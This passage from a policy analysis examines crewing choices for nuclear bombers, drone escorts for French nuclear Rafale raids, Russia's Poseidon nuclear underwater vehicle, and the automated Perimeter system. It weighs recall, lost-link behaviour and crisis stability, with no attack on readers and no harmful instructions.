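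These numbers cover equipment faults but not human errors like those made in 2007. On 29 August that year, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 for a flight to Barksdale in Louisiana. The missiles were supposed to carry dummy payloads, but the six under one wing had nuclear warheads. The bomber stood on the airfield overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew south the next day. About 36 hours passed before anybody realised the warheads were missing from their store. Several teams had skipped checks, and the crew member who inspected the missiles before take-off looked only at the ones with dummy payloads under the other wing.

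The design criteria require that no two independent human errors be enough to prearm or release a weapon, and no weapon was armed or released at Minot. The loading procedures failed because the errors were far from independent. If two checkers each miss a wrong label once in a thousand times, and both actually look, they will both miss it once in a million times. But if the second assumes that the first has looked, the pair is hardly better than one person. A scanner that read an electronic tag on every missile would probably have caught the mistake before the missiles left storage. The B-52's full crew gave no protection because nobody aboard knew that the missiles carried nuclear warheads.

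### From an empty cockpit to a second pilot

The Air Force wanted the B-21 Raider, a stealth bomber that can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, to be able to fly with or without a crew. In July 2011 General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that nobody had shown him anything that required a person in the next bomber. When they raised its nuclear mission, he answered that nobody rides in a ballistic missile or a cruise missile either.

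Five months later Iran displayed a captured RQ-170, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone, largely intact. Iran claimed that its specialists had taken control of the aircraft electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Either explanation would be an argument against arming a drone with nuclear weapons. If the RQ-170 had carried a nuclear bomb, Iran would have obtained a warhead. Locks and command disable might have kept Iran from detonating it, but Iran would still have had the nuclear material and could have studied the design.

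Crews are also vulnerable to deception, as the false radio call to the lost U-2 pilot in 1962 shows. False satellite signals are harder to challenge than a voice, and a person who distrusts the instruments can at least look out of the window. General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, said in 2016 that he very much liked having a person in the loop, particularly for a bomber with a nuclear mission.

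The timing of the decision to use a weapon answers Cartwright's comparison better than Rand's preference does. The only nuclear weapon that the Air Force now authorises for the B-52H is the AGM-86B cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that flies to its target alone after release and cannot be recalled. But people have already decided to use the missile by the time it leaves the bomber, and ballistic missiles stay in guarded silos or submarines until people make that decision. A bomber may carry its weapons for many hours before anyone decides, then bring them home after a recall message, and the crew must lock the permissive action links again as soon as practical. An uncrewed bomber would have to be reliable throughout those hours, with live weapons aboard and no decision to use them. Russia has accepted a version of this risk at sea with Poseidon.

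By 2025 the argument was about which two people should fly the B-21. In a memo to Air Force leaders on 15 August, General Thomas Bussiere, one of Rand's successors, proposed one pilot and one weapon systems officer, a specialist in weapons and sensors. He wrote that the job demanded a mix of skills, from flying and managing sensors to replanning an attack in combat, according to The War Zone's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities*. Exchange Monitor (2025) noted that the service was then 2,000 pilots short. Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Reviews B-21 Crew Structure for Long Missions* reported that the acting vice chief of staff called the memo pre-decisional. Bussiere left his post soon afterwards.

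The Air Force rejected the proposal on 9 July 2026. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Confirms Two-Pilot Crew For B-21 Raider* (2026) reports that the service had first evaluated which crew would be best. In the official statement, published by Air Force Reserve Command, the Air Force said it chose two pilots because they best suited the aircraft's mission, and it promised pilot training for selected weapons officers. A pilot and a weapons officer could also satisfy the two-person rule, since the rule depends on the ability to spot a wrong act, which a weapons officer can do without being able to land the aircraft.

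The decision has not ended talk of an uncrewed B-21. Airforce Technology's *US Air Force confirms B-21 Raider will have two-pilot crew* still describes the bomber as adaptable for uncrewed missions. Stassis (2026), in *B-21 Raider to fly with two-pilot configuration*, reports that the Air Force plans to build at least 100 in variants with and without pilots. An uncrewed version that carried only conventional weapons would not break the nuclear safety rules. An opponent who believed that nuclear-armed B-21s always carried a crew might even find an uncrewed one reassuring, but could not tell from radar whether anyone was in the cockpit.

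The first operational B-21 should reach its base in South Dakota in 2027, but the current instruction does not cover the aircraft. The Air Force will have to approve safety rules for the B-21 before it carries nuclear weapons. An uncrewed nuclear version would need very different rules from those for the B-2 and B-52.

### The price of keeping people aboard

*Il bombardiere del futuro è quasi pronto*, an article on the B-21 in the Italian newspaper Il Giornale, recalls that B-2s flew for about 37 hours from Missouri to strike Iranian nuclear sites and return. Two pilots can manage such a flight only by taking turns to rest, so for much of the flight only one is awake to notice problems. On a nuclear mission, the consent switches would still require both pilots. Software that monitored the pilot who was awake could make up for some of this lost oversight without replacing anyone.

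An uncrewed bomber would have no such limit. With refuelling, it could stay aloft until its engines needed maintenance, out of reach of an attack on its base. That would make a second-strike force harder to destroy. It would also revive the airborne alerts that led to the accidents at Palomares and Thule, and each extra hour in the air with live weapons would add to the risk of a collision or fire.

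Eight airmen died in those two crashes, and in a nuclear war crews would have to fly through heavy air defences with little chance of returning. Sparing them is a strong reason to fly bombers without crews. But removing the crew could make leaders more willing to send the aircraft, as with uncrewed underwater vehicles.

American rules do not always require two people in the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI 91-112* (2022) sets parallel safety rules for nuclear-capable fighters, including the single-seat F-35A. The design criteria also allow one person to fly a multi-crew aircraft into combat, but somebody must set the controls for single-person consent before take-off, because nobody may switch to it in flight. Anyone who accepts a lone pilot with a nuclear bomb therefore cannot object to an uncrewed bomber solely because there is no second observer in the air.

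The remaining objection to an uncrewed bomber is that all its radios could be jammed. A lone pilot on board could still judge whether the aircraft is lost, whether to disable the weapon and where to land, but a crew on the ground could not, so the aircraft's programmers would have to settle those questions before takeoff.

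## Uncrewed escorts for nuclear-armed aircraft

An air force may use uncrewed aircraft to protect crewed ones that carry nuclear weapons. France has come closest to announcing such a plan. It already carries nuclear missiles on the Rafale, a fighter built by Dassault Aviation, and wants the next version, the Rafale F5, to fly with combat drones. The United States considered flying drones with its bombers and dropped the idea in 2022, but has since left open the option of returning to it.

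### What France has announced

On 8 October 2024 Sébastien Lecornu, then the French armed forces minister, announced a stealthy combat drone to accompany the Rafale F5. He spoke at the 60th anniversary of the Strategic Air Forces, the command that flies France's airborne nuclear missions. Dassault called the timing significant and gave 2033 as the target date, in an announcement carried by ASDNews (*Unmanned combat aerial vehicle program kicks off as part Rafale F5 standard*, 2024). The drone would build on the nEUROn, an experimental stealth aircraft developed by six European countries and first flown in 2012.

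The F5 will also carry the ASN4G, a nuclear missile designed to manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. In *La dissuasion nucléaire française* (2026), an issue of the ministry's magazine Esprit défense, General Stéphane Virem, who commands the Strategic Air Forces, said the missile would enter service in 2035.

Official texts link the F5 firmly to the nuclear missile, but the drone only loosely. The closest link is in Lecornu's anniversary speech, *Ordre du jour* (2024). He said that the F5 must get through the toughest defences to reach its launch point for the ASN4G, and soon afterwards that the drone would fly ahead of the Rafale, prepare its way and make penetration easier. But he presented the drone as support for all the air force's operational missions, giving reconnaissance, air combat and attacks on ground targets as examples. Three days later, the Ministère des Armées'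 press release *Rafale standard F5* (2024) added the suppression of enemy air defences and "first entry", which means opening the way into defended airspace. It named no nuclear task for the drone, although it described the F5 itself as an aircraft for both nuclear and conventional missions.

French exercises give a better reason to expect drones on a nuclear raid. The Strategic Air Forces rehearse one four times a year in an operation called Poker. In March 2026 about forty aircraft took part, some carrying mock-ups of the missile, and the crews flew for more than five hours through simulated defences and GPS jamming. According to Esprit défense, fighters without a nuclear role helped the raid get through. A drone that suppresses air defences would do similar work, so France could add it to a nuclear raid without changing its tactics much. The government has not committed to doing so in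 any of these texts.

The plans for controlling the drone are also vague. Dassault promised "autonomous control (with man-in-the-loop)", as quoted in The Aviationist's *France Announces Development of Rafale F5 With New UCAV And Nuclear Missile* (2024). The phrase does not specify whether a person would approve only weapon launches or also jamming and changes of course. General Jérôme Bellanger, head of the French air force, told parliament in April 2026 that the crewed aircraft or a possibly distant command post would direct such drones. In a first trial in 2028, the crew will give general orders while software handles part of the route and some of the actions, according to Buzzarena's *Le Rafale ne combattra plus seul, la France prépare son premier vol avec un drone de combat en 2028*.

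By late 2026 the stealth drone was in doubt. Bellanger said in the April hearing that the choice between a stealthy combat drone and other types of collaborative drone was not settled, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 55* (2026). The Sénat's *Actualisation de la LPM 2024-2030* (2026) reports that the French Senate's defence committee complained that the government's draft spending law did not mention the stealth drone. The committee proposed a demonstrator by 2035. The updated law now includes that goal, but it does not guarantee an operational fleet by then. Buzzarena's *Rafale F5* reports that Éric Trappier, Dassault's chief executive, told senators on 1 July that the drone programme had still not been launched. The head of the procurement agency said that the law provided no money for new companion drones.

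Work on the Rafale is further along. According to HuffPost Greece's *Rafale F5*, the procurement agency ordered early work on the F5's engine, radar and self-protection equipment in September 2026, and the aircraft is expected to enter service around 2033. France may buy or rent a foreign drone for the 2028 trial. If these dates hold, the stealth drone will be at best a demonstrator when the ASN4G enters service, and any escort available by then will probably be a cheaper model.

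### American drones and the range of a bomber

The US Air Force's companion drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are jets that cost roughly a third as much as a fighter. The service eventually wants 1,000 of them. Seck (2026) reports in *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* that it chose General Atomics and Anduril on 16 June 2026 to produce the first two models. The Air Force has asked for $1.1 billion to buy the drones in the 2027 budget year and another $1.4 billion to develop them.

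Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, suggested in 2021 that drones could also accompany bombers. A year later, however, he said that drones with a range similar to a bomber's were "not turning out to be cost-effective", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Global Strike Boss*. A drone that flies as far as a bomber needs much more fuel, and therefore a larger airframe and bigger engines, so it is no longer cheap enough to risk. A short-range drone could join the bomber near the target instead, but it would need a base or a tanker closer to the enemy.

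General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Global Strike Command, said in December 2024 that uncrewed escorts for bombers were not in the plan. He wanted the fighter force to develop the concept first. His subordinate Major General Jason Armagost was more encouraging and pointed out that a bomber has many radios and often a larger crew to manage drones.

Bussiere's successor, General Stephen Davis, took over in November 2025 and held much the same position. In his first interview in the post, The War Zone's *B-21 Raider Future Insights From Global Strike Command’s Top General*, he said that drones might one day join the bombers but that their range would limit them on missions flown from the United States. He thought the B-21 was a more logical partner for them than the B-52. He also expected the F-47, a crewed stealth fighter in development, to fly with the B-21 in some circumstances. The Air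 Force is designing its drones mainly to work with fighters such as the F-47, so they could end up flying near a B-21 without being assigned to it. Davis did not say whether any of this would apply to nuclear missions.

### An escort mission from take-off to landing

No air force has published a procedure for flying drones with nuclear-armed aircraft, but French practice and planned equipment provide enough detail for an example. Suppose two Rafales carrying nuclear missiles take off during a crisis, with four armed drones assigned to escort them. The French president may launch such a raid before deciding whether to use the weapons, and may recall it if the opponent gives way. Virem called the ability to recall a raid an essential feature of the airborne force. For part of the flight, the drones would be protecting weapons that nobody has yet ordered the crews to fire.

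The drones would probably meet the Rafales on the way. The procurement agency is looking for a drone that can fly faster than Mach 0.8, about 850 kilometres an hour at cruising height, and operate up to 1,000 kilometres from its base. At that speed it would fly that distance and back in less than two and a half hours, half the length of a Poker raid.

At the meeting point, the drone's software must hold a safe distance and decide when to abandon an approach. If the drone closes on the leader at 20 metres a second and its position data freeze for two seconds, it will be 40 metres closer than it has calculated. A collision could kill the crew and, as at Palomares, drop a nuclear weapon into the sea or onto another country. The drones do not have to fly wingtip to wingtip with the Rafale to protect it, and keeping them several kilometres away would remove most of this risk. Refuelling does require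 close flying, so the drones should use a different tanker from the armed aircraft.

When a drone scouts ahead, its software chooses where to search and when to transmit. In July 2026 Dassault and Harmattan AI, a French company, demonstrated a drone-mounted sensor that located an air-defence radar several tens of kilometres away. The drone sent the position to a Rafale, which simulated an attack, according to Boursorama's *Dassault Aviation teste "NAMIB", nouveau produit de guerre électronique*. The sensor finds a radar by listening to its signals, which does not reveal the drone's position, but sending the result to the Rafale might.

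An opponent that detects several drones in a line can estimate where the aircraft behind them are heading. On a conventional raid, France could lose some aircraft as a result. If the opponent suspects a nuclear raid and the line points towards its missile bases or its capital, it may disperse its own nuclear forces or prepare to fire them.

The drones would also reach every border before the Rafale, by about seven minutes if they flew 100 kilometres ahead. If the president wants the raid to wait outside hostile airspace, the drones need their own holding line, well short of the border. False satellite navigation signals could still lead a drone across the border.

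Near the target area, the drones may suppress air defences by jamming radars, acting as decoys or firing missiles. The Rafale's crew could approve every shot if they had time, but they would also be flying low, avoiding missiles and listening for a presidential order. An instruction such as "deal with the radars on this route" would let the software choose what to fire at and when.

If a drone attacks a radar before the president has decided anything, the drone starts the fighting. The president can recall the aircraft afterwards but cannot undo the attack. If the radar also serves the opponent's early-warning network, the opponent may interpret its loss as the start of a much larger strike.

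Friendly fire is another danger at this stage. Aircraft trying to stay hidden transmit as little as possible, so a drone has few signals to help it identify friendly aircraft. If the Rafale swerves to avoid a missile and the drone does not receive its new position, the drone may detect an unknown aircraft where it expects none. Designers could prevent the drone from firing towards any area where the Rafale might be. That would protect the crew and the warhead, but an enemy fighter could then attack from that direction without the drone firing at it.

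**Lost link.** A 2026 Sénat report on drone warfare found that drones have to act with increasing autonomy where jamming blocks almost all radio and satellite navigation. That is sensible for a drone hunting vehicles at the front, but on a nuclear raid the lost message may be the recall. Suppose each of the four drones has a 95 percent chance of receiving it. If the failures are independent, all four will receive it about 81 percent of the time, so at least one drone will miss almost one recall in five. If that drone is programmed to carry on and attack when it loses its link, it will attack the opponent after the president has cancelled the raid.

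A drone that turns back along its route may meet the aircraft behind it or lead enemy fighters to the tankers. It would probably be better to program the drone to stop using weapons and leave by a separate path at a fixed height. An enemy with a powerful jammer could then deprive the Rafales of their escort, but the crews could still complete the mission or turn back.

**Return.** If the Rafales are recalled before a nuclear strike, they fly home with their missiles still aboard. That flight needs as much care as the flight out, but everyone is tired and French air defences are on alert for intruders. If a damaged drone transmits the wrong identification code, those defences could fire missiles that endanger the aircraft beside it. The drone's software also has to choose between trying to reach a runway, landing elsewhere and ditching in the sea. Sending the drones to a different base would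 prevent a crash from blocking the runway that the armed aircraft need.

### Reading the formation from outside

France wants its opponents to notice some of its nuclear preparations. Esprit défense lists steps that the president can order one after another, including stopping training flights, arming aircraft with conventional and then nuclear weapons, and placing them on visible alert. Other flights are deliberately ambiguous. Virem said long-distance conventional missions use largely the same equipment and skills as nuclear raids, and that France's competitors have to interpret such flights for themselves.

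Drones would give these competitors one more thing to interpret, and their conclusions would depend on French habits in peacetime and in earlier wars. Suppose that one raid in a hundred is nuclear, and that drones accompany every nuclear raid but only one conventional raid in ten. An observer who sees drones should raise the estimated chance of a nuclear raid from 1 percent to about 9 percent. If drones accompany every raid, the estimate should stay at 1 percent.

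An air force that wants to avoid false alarms should therefore use the same drones routinely on conventional missions. France appears to be moving towards this, since every task it has announced for them is conventional. But routine use also makes a real nuclear signal harder to recognise, and France relies on such signals to warn an opponent before anyone fires. In a crisis, leaders may also disregard how the drones are usually used. If they already expect a nuclear attack, they will probably interpret four drones clearing a path for two Rafales as a nuclear attack.

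Under a policy announced in March 2026, France invites European allies to contribute conventional forces to its nuclear activities and may temporarily station nuclear-capable aircraft on their territory. If an ally provided the escort drones, an opponent could reasonably treat that ally as part of the nuclear raid, even if its government had no say over the weapons.

### Whether escorts are worth the risk

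The main argument for escorts is that more of the crewed aircraft would survive. Bellanger said that the drones would take the risks, or at least more of them than a crewed aircraft. Suppose a Rafale has to pass four air-defence sites, each with a 20 percent chance of shooting it down. It gets through about 41 percent of the time. If drones disable two of the sites, the chance rises to 64 percent. Assuming that each aircraft's fate is independent of the others', France would have to send five aircraft without the drones, but only three with them, for a 90 percent chance that at least one gets through. Using the drones would therefore also put fewer warheads in the air.

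Better odds of getting through might also give leaders more time. A president who expects the defences to destroy most of the raid has a reason to send it early, before the enemy is fully prepared. With more confidence in the aircraft, the president could keep them on the ground or hold them outside enemy airspace while diplomats talk. This resembles the argument for a secure second-strike force, but it is weaker because an escort protects aircraft only in flight, and a surprise attack could still destroy them on the runway.

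An escort also carries no nuclear warhead. If the enemy shoots it down or captures it, the owner loses an aircraft and perhaps some secrets, but the crew of the nuclear-armed aircraft keeps custody of the weapon. In this respect, a drone with conventional missiles would be safer than the nuclear-armed F-102s of 1962. Because it has no pilot to lose, it could also hold fire even under attack.

Escort drones that open a path for a retaliatory raid can also open one for a surprise attack, and the defender cannot tell from their design which the owner intends. If the drones can destroy sites that protect the defender's own nuclear forces, the defender has more reason to put those forces on alert early. The extra time that escorts give one president may therefore partly reduce the time available to the other.

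Long-range missiles also weaken the case for drone escorts. The B-52 fires its nuclear cruise missiles from a distance, and the ASN4G's speed should help it get through defences that the Rafale never has to approach. Drones would help only against defences the aircraft meets before it fires. Depending on the target, the crewed fighters, decoys and longer-range jamming that aircraft must rely on today may be enough. Escorts make more sense for a bomber such as the B-21, which the Air Force designed to fly deep into defended airspace, but the range problem is worst for bombers.

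Another concern is that crews may stop watching their drones closely. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, said that pilots new to the drones at first wanted to control every detail. As they grew comfortable, their attitude became "Nah, I don't need to see that", he told a panel, according to Seck. He meant this as good news, and on most missions it probably is, because a pilot who watches every drone cannot do much else. But the pilots' comfort shows only that the drones behaved well in trials. A crew used to ignoring its escorts may be slow to notice that one has crossed a border or has not turned back.

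According to Buzzarena's article on the possible purchase of American drones, France intends to keep control of the software, weapons and data even if it works with a foreign partner. That may be hard to guarantee if it buys a ready-made aircraft for trials. An escort's software has no connection to the warhead, so the American checks for sabotage in nuclear weapons software might not cover it, even though the drone could ram the aircraft that carries the weapon.

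The risks and benefits of using escort drones depend on whether they attack before or after a president orders a nuclear strike. After the order, a drone that attacks the wrong radar adds little to the danger. Before it, the same mistake could start the war that the president is still trying to avoid. Attacking early also brings less benefit, because the Rafales may never need to enter enemy airspace. An air force could keep the drones behind the crewed aircraft, with their weapons locked, until the order arrives. But the drones would then have to overtake the Rafales before reaching the defences, and they would need a working radio link when the enemy has most reason to jam it.

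## Poseidon: a nuclear weapon carried by a vehicle without a crew

Poseidon, a Russian underwater vehicle about 20 metres long, would carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean with nobody aboard, unlike the escort drones that France and the United States have discussed, which would only fly near nuclear weapons. A crewed submarine takes Poseidon to sea and releases it, and a small nuclear reactor then drives it to its target. Outsiders get most of their information about Poseidon from the Russian government and have few ways to check it.

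### Claims, doubts and progress by 2026

President Putin confirmed the Poseidon project in March 2018 and called it a response to American missile defences. *A Stable Nuclear Future*, by the American security researchers Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), reports his claim that Poseidon could attack coastal targets and aircraft carrier groups, relying on speed, depth, manoeuvrability and quietness. Published figures for its top speed range from 60 or 70 knots to 100 knots (185 kilometres an hour). The highest figure comes from El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* (2026), which also gives a range of up to 10,000 kilometres and an operating depth of about 1,000 metres.

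On 29 October 2025 Putin told wounded soldiers in a Moscow hospital that Russia had tested Poseidon the day before. He said that, for the first time, a submarine had launched the vehicle with its booster motor and the reactor had then started and "powered the vehicle for a certain period of time" (Navy Leaders, *Russia claims nuclear underwater drone test success*). He also said the warhead was much more powerful than that of the Sarmat, Russia's newest intercontinental missile. He did not say where the test took place or give other details, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Putin says Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone was tested successfully*. Even if accurate, his account does not show that Poseidon can cross an ocean and find a port.

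The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026) argues that Russia cannot test the complete weapon without risking an environmental catastrophe and finds no confirmation that a finished one exists. It also rejects the claim, popular on Russian television, that Poseidon could drown Britain under a radioactive tsunami, because calculations show that an underwater nuclear explosion cannot produce such a wave. Without that wave, the damage would not reach as far inland, but a large warhead would still destroy a harbour if it exploded there.

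Analysts also disagree about whether NATO could detect Poseidon by its sound. H. I. Sutton, a naval analyst whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, doubts that it is especially quiet. If it makes too much noise at high speed, it may have to travel slowly to stay hidden. At 30 knots, for instance, a 4,000-nautical-mile trip would take five and a half days.

Russian statements in July 2026 caused some confusion about whether the weapon was already in service. On Navy Day, 26 July, Putin said that work on Poseidon was in its final stage and that Russia was moving towards putting it on combat duty, according to Петров's *Беспилотный подводный аппарат "Посейдон" вскоре поставят на боевое дежурство* (2026). The same day Admiral Alexander Moiseev, the head of the navy, said that the fleet already had a carrier for it, as РИА Новости's *Носитель "Посейдона" уже есть в составе ВМФ, заявил главком* (2026)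 reported. Military Watch Magazine then announced in the headline of *Россия достала козырь* (2026) that the nuclear drone itself had gone on duty, though Moiseev had been talking about the submarine that carries it.

He probably meant the Belgorod, which entered service in 2022 and has four launch tubes for Poseidon. The Khabarovsk, the first submarine built specially for the weapon, began sea trials in August 2026 and reportedly has six. Military Watch Magazine names a second boat of the same class, the Orenburg, but The Insider describes the Khabarovsk as the only one. Tests were continuing in October 2026, and Russian experts expected the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030, according to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

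### What the vehicle decides and who sends it

After release, Poseidon has to steer, hold its depth and run its reactor without a person at the controls. Engineers can write fixed rules for all of this, much as they do for an airliner's autopilot. A Russian article from 2016 suggested that Poseidon might also use artificial intelligence to evade anti-submarine forces. Sutton instead expects it to take a simple, fairly direct route, because simple systems are reliable. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon could choose its own target.

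Putin's claim about aircraft carriers makes this harder to settle. Planners can enter a port's position before launch, but a carrier sailing at 30 knots could be 300 nautical miles away after ten hours. To hit one from a distance, Poseidon would need either updated information from outside or sensors and software that recognise a carrier group. If it relied on its own sensors and software, people might choose the kind of target while software picked the ships, and a mistake could destroy a convoy of merchant vessels.

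Russia's nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. The government has not explained what happens between that decision and the explosion. It is unclear whether a submarine's captain could physically launch a Poseidon without a code from Moscow, or whether the vehicle needs another signal after launch before its warhead can explode.

A further signal would matter greatly if Poseidon can wait at sea. According to 凤凰网, Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert, told Izvestia that it could stay motionless in the ocean and start its mission as soon as a signal arrived. Horowitz and colleagues also mention reports of a launcher on the seabed. Either way, a crew could put the weapon in place months before anyone decided to use it.

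There is some evidence that Russia does not plan to rely on Poseidons waiting alone. The experts in the Izvestia report expect Russia to build more submarines like the Khabarovsk, because at least one must always be on patrol. A navy that trusted its weapons to wait alone would have less need to keep a crewed submarine at sea with them.

### Compared with a missile in flight

A ballistic missile also has no crew, and nobody steers it after launch. General Cartwright used this comparison to defend the idea of an uncrewed bomber, but it fits Poseidon better because Poseidon does not return. If Russia releases Poseidon only after the president has ordered an attack, people have decided to use it, just as they do with a missile. Horowitz and colleagues therefore class it as a delivery vehicle rather than an uncrewed launch platform, which a state can send on patrol and recover.

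The comparison is weaker for what can happen between launch and arrival.

| | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Poseidon |
|---|---|---|
| Time to target | About half an hour | To New York at 70 knots: about 57 hours from Bear Island in the Barents Sea, or 10.5 hours from near Bermuda (Horowitz and colleagues) |
| Recall after launch | Impossible | Unknown |
| Loss or capture | A failed missile usually breaks up or crashes within minutes | A failed vehicle could lie on the seabed with its reactor and warhead |
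| Waiting while armed | In a silo or submarine under a crew's control | In a crewed submarine, or possibly alone at sea |

Suppose Russia launches a Poseidon from the Barents Sea and agrees to a ceasefire ten hours later. A missile fired at the same time would already have hit its target, but Poseidon would still have 47 hours to travel. If Moscow can recall it, the slow journey gives both governments a chance to save the target city. If not, the attack would continue despite the ceasefire, and Russia might have to tell the Americans where to look for the weapon and hope they could sink it.

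Reliable recall would be difficult. Seawater absorbs most radio signals, so the vehicle might have to rise towards the surface to receive orders, which could expose it. Any channel that accepts a genuine order to stop could also accept a forged one. Horowitz and colleagues point out that cutting the link would close this route to hackers but make recall impossible, and that malicious code could still get in through the software used to maintain the vehicle.

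Poseidon's designers must also decide what it should do when it receives no signal. An escort drone that loses contact can stop using its weapons and leave. For a weapon meant to retaliate, lost contact could mean that an antenna is broken or that Moscow has been destroyed. If the vehicle aborts its attack whenever it loses contact, an enemy can prevent retaliation by destroying the transmitters. But a vehicle that continues without contact could miss a recall order and destroy a port after the war has ended.

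A breakdown would cause trouble even in peacetime. In 2019 a prototype of the Burevestnik, Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, exploded at a test site and killed five scientists, according to the Arms Control Association. An accident with Poseidon could instead leave the vehicle largely intact in deep water, where a rival navy might find and recover it, as the United States recovered its own bomb off Palomares. Russia might not know whether its weapon had sunk, drifted away or been taken by another country.

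People can repair or disable a missile waiting in a silo, but not a Poseidon waiting alone at sea. Like a bomber on patrol, a Poseidon would be exposed for a long time, but it would not have the crew that American rules require and could not return to base when the crisis ended.

### Why a state might accept the risk

Horowitz and colleagues explain why governments may judge these dangers differently. Automation brings a risk of accidents, hacking and misunderstanding, but it may help nuclear forces survive an attack or respond in time. A state that is confident in its second-strike force gains little from this protection and has little reason to take the risk, while one that expects to lose most of its weapons or its communications in a surprise attack has more to gain and may accept it. Horowitz and colleagues predict that states in the weaker position will be more willing to automate their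 warning systems and launch procedures, deploy uncrewed nuclear carriers, or let software select targets.

Putin's stated reason for building Poseidon fits this argument. Russian leaders fear that missile defences could stop any Russian missiles that survived an American strike, and an underwater vehicle avoids those defences.

A government's own explanation is weak evidence, however, because almost any state would call such a weapon a defensive necessity. Russia also has the world's largest and most diverse nuclear stockpile, as Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the US Air Force told Congress in his *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (2026). Such a stockpile should survive a first strike, so Russia fits the argument only if the argument is about how secure its leaders feel. To test that version, researchers need evidence of the leaders' fear other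 than Poseidon itself, since the fear is supposed to explain the weapon.

The project may also have had other motives. Soviet designers considered a giant nuclear torpedo as an alternative to missiles in the 1950s, before missile defence was a serious obstacle. The Insider traces the present project to the 1980s, which fits fear of missile defence better because President Reagan announced a large missile-defence programme in 1983. It also mentions accusations that one of the project's main purposes was to siphon off state funds. William Alberque, a military analyst quoted in Slovenske novice's *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic*, thinks Poseidon is designed for retaliation but serves in practice to put pressure on the West. Political signalling probably influenced at least the publicity around the October 2025 test, which came a week after a Burevestnik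 test and nuclear launch drills (Dawn, *Russia tests nuclear-capable Poseidon super torpedo, Putin says*).

Perimeter, a Soviet system for ensuring retaliation, is a better test of the argument, although accounts of it differ and some former officials said that it never entered service. According to interviews cited by Horowitz and colleagues, officers would switch it on during a crisis. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to halt arrived within a set period, somewhere between fifteen minutes and an hour, it would transfer launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker. Those officers could fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missile silos.

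Soviet leaders apparently feared that a first strike would kill everyone able to order retaliation, and they turned to automation, in the Perimeter system, to keep retaliation possible. This supports the argument, but on these accounts they still left the final launch to people. A Poseidon programmed to attack after losing contact would go further than Perimeter did.

### Whether a slow weapon makes a crisis safer

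The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, which makes little sense if its purpose was to deter an American attack. Former officers said Perimeter was meant to calm their own leaders. If retaliation was certain, they did not have to launch missiles because of an ambiguous warning.

Poseidon could have the same effect. Suppose Russian radars show an attack that may be a false alarm. Leaders who think their missiles will soon be destroyed or intercepted have only minutes to decide whether to launch. If they trust several Poseidons at sea to survive and get through, they can wait to see whether anything explodes. Poseidon is also poorly suited to a surprise attack because it needs two days to arrive, and it cannot reach missile silos far inland. The United States would therefore have less reason to fear it than a new fast missile.

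Horowitz and colleagues think Poseidon would benefit Russia only marginally. It can threaten ports and coastal cities but not inland command centres and missile forces, so it would not reassure leaders who believe they must be able to hit those too. Russia already threatens New York with missiles on land and in submarines. Even if the prospect of losing that city would deter any American president, Poseidon adds little to what Russia can already do unless American defences become far better at stopping those missiles.

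The calming effect also depends on where the weapon starts. From a hiding place 20 nautical miles off an American submarine base, Poseidon would need about 17 minutes at 70 knots, less time than a missile fired from Russia would take. It could destroy submarines in port without the rocket flame that gives early-warning satellites their first sign of an attack. If the United States believed that Russia had placed Poseidons near its coast, it would have a strong reason to hunt for them and the submarines that carry them, even in a conventional war. Russia might then release more of them before it lost the chance, and both sides would again be under pressure to act early.

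In a smaller war, Poseidon would be a poor choice for a limited strike on land, because the victim would be unlikely to see an attack with such a huge warhead as limited. There are fewer civilians at sea, and Horowitz and colleagues think confidence in Poseidon might make Russian leaders more willing to threaten or carry out a nuclear attack on ships. The threat could make Western navies more cautious, or it could lead Washington to promise a nuclear response.

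Richard Connolly of RUSI, a British defence institute, says in Slovenske novice that spending billions on defences against Poseidon makes little sense, because Russia would use it only after a general nuclear war had begun. If he is right, Poseidon would add little to the destruction of such a war, and most of the added danger would come earlier, from tests, patrols and anything Russia released into the sea during a crisis.

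Russia can keep the weapon and avoid much of that danger by leaving every Poseidon in its submarine's tube until the president orders an attack. A submarine can hide a Poseidon as well as the open seabed can, and its crew can bring the weapon home. Used this way, Poseidon is mainly a very slow missile, and it would be safer than a fast one if it could be reliably recalled after launch.

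## Uncrewed vehicles that guard or follow missile submarines

A ballistic missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles that it can fire from underwater, and it survives by staying hidden. Navies are developing uncrewed vehicles that could guard these submarines, and others that could find and follow them. Neither kind would carry a nuclear weapon, but both could create risks. If a vehicle follows a submarine, the country that owns the submarine may fear a disarming attack, meaning one that destroys its nuclear weapons before it can use them. A guard vehicle could lead an opponent to the submarine.

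### Many warheads in a few hulls

Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France keeps most of its warheads there. In 2019, 14 Ohio-class submarines carried 70 percent of the United States' deployed strategic warheads, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Modernizing the U.S. Sea-based Strategic Deterrent Force* (2019). The report called submarines on patrol "virtually undetectable". The US Navy plans to replace the Ohio class with 12 Columbia-class submarines. Rear Admiral John Tammen, then the Navy's director of undersea warfare, said the country needed all 12 to keep its nuclear forces credible (Burgess, *Navy Undersea Warfare Director*, 2019).

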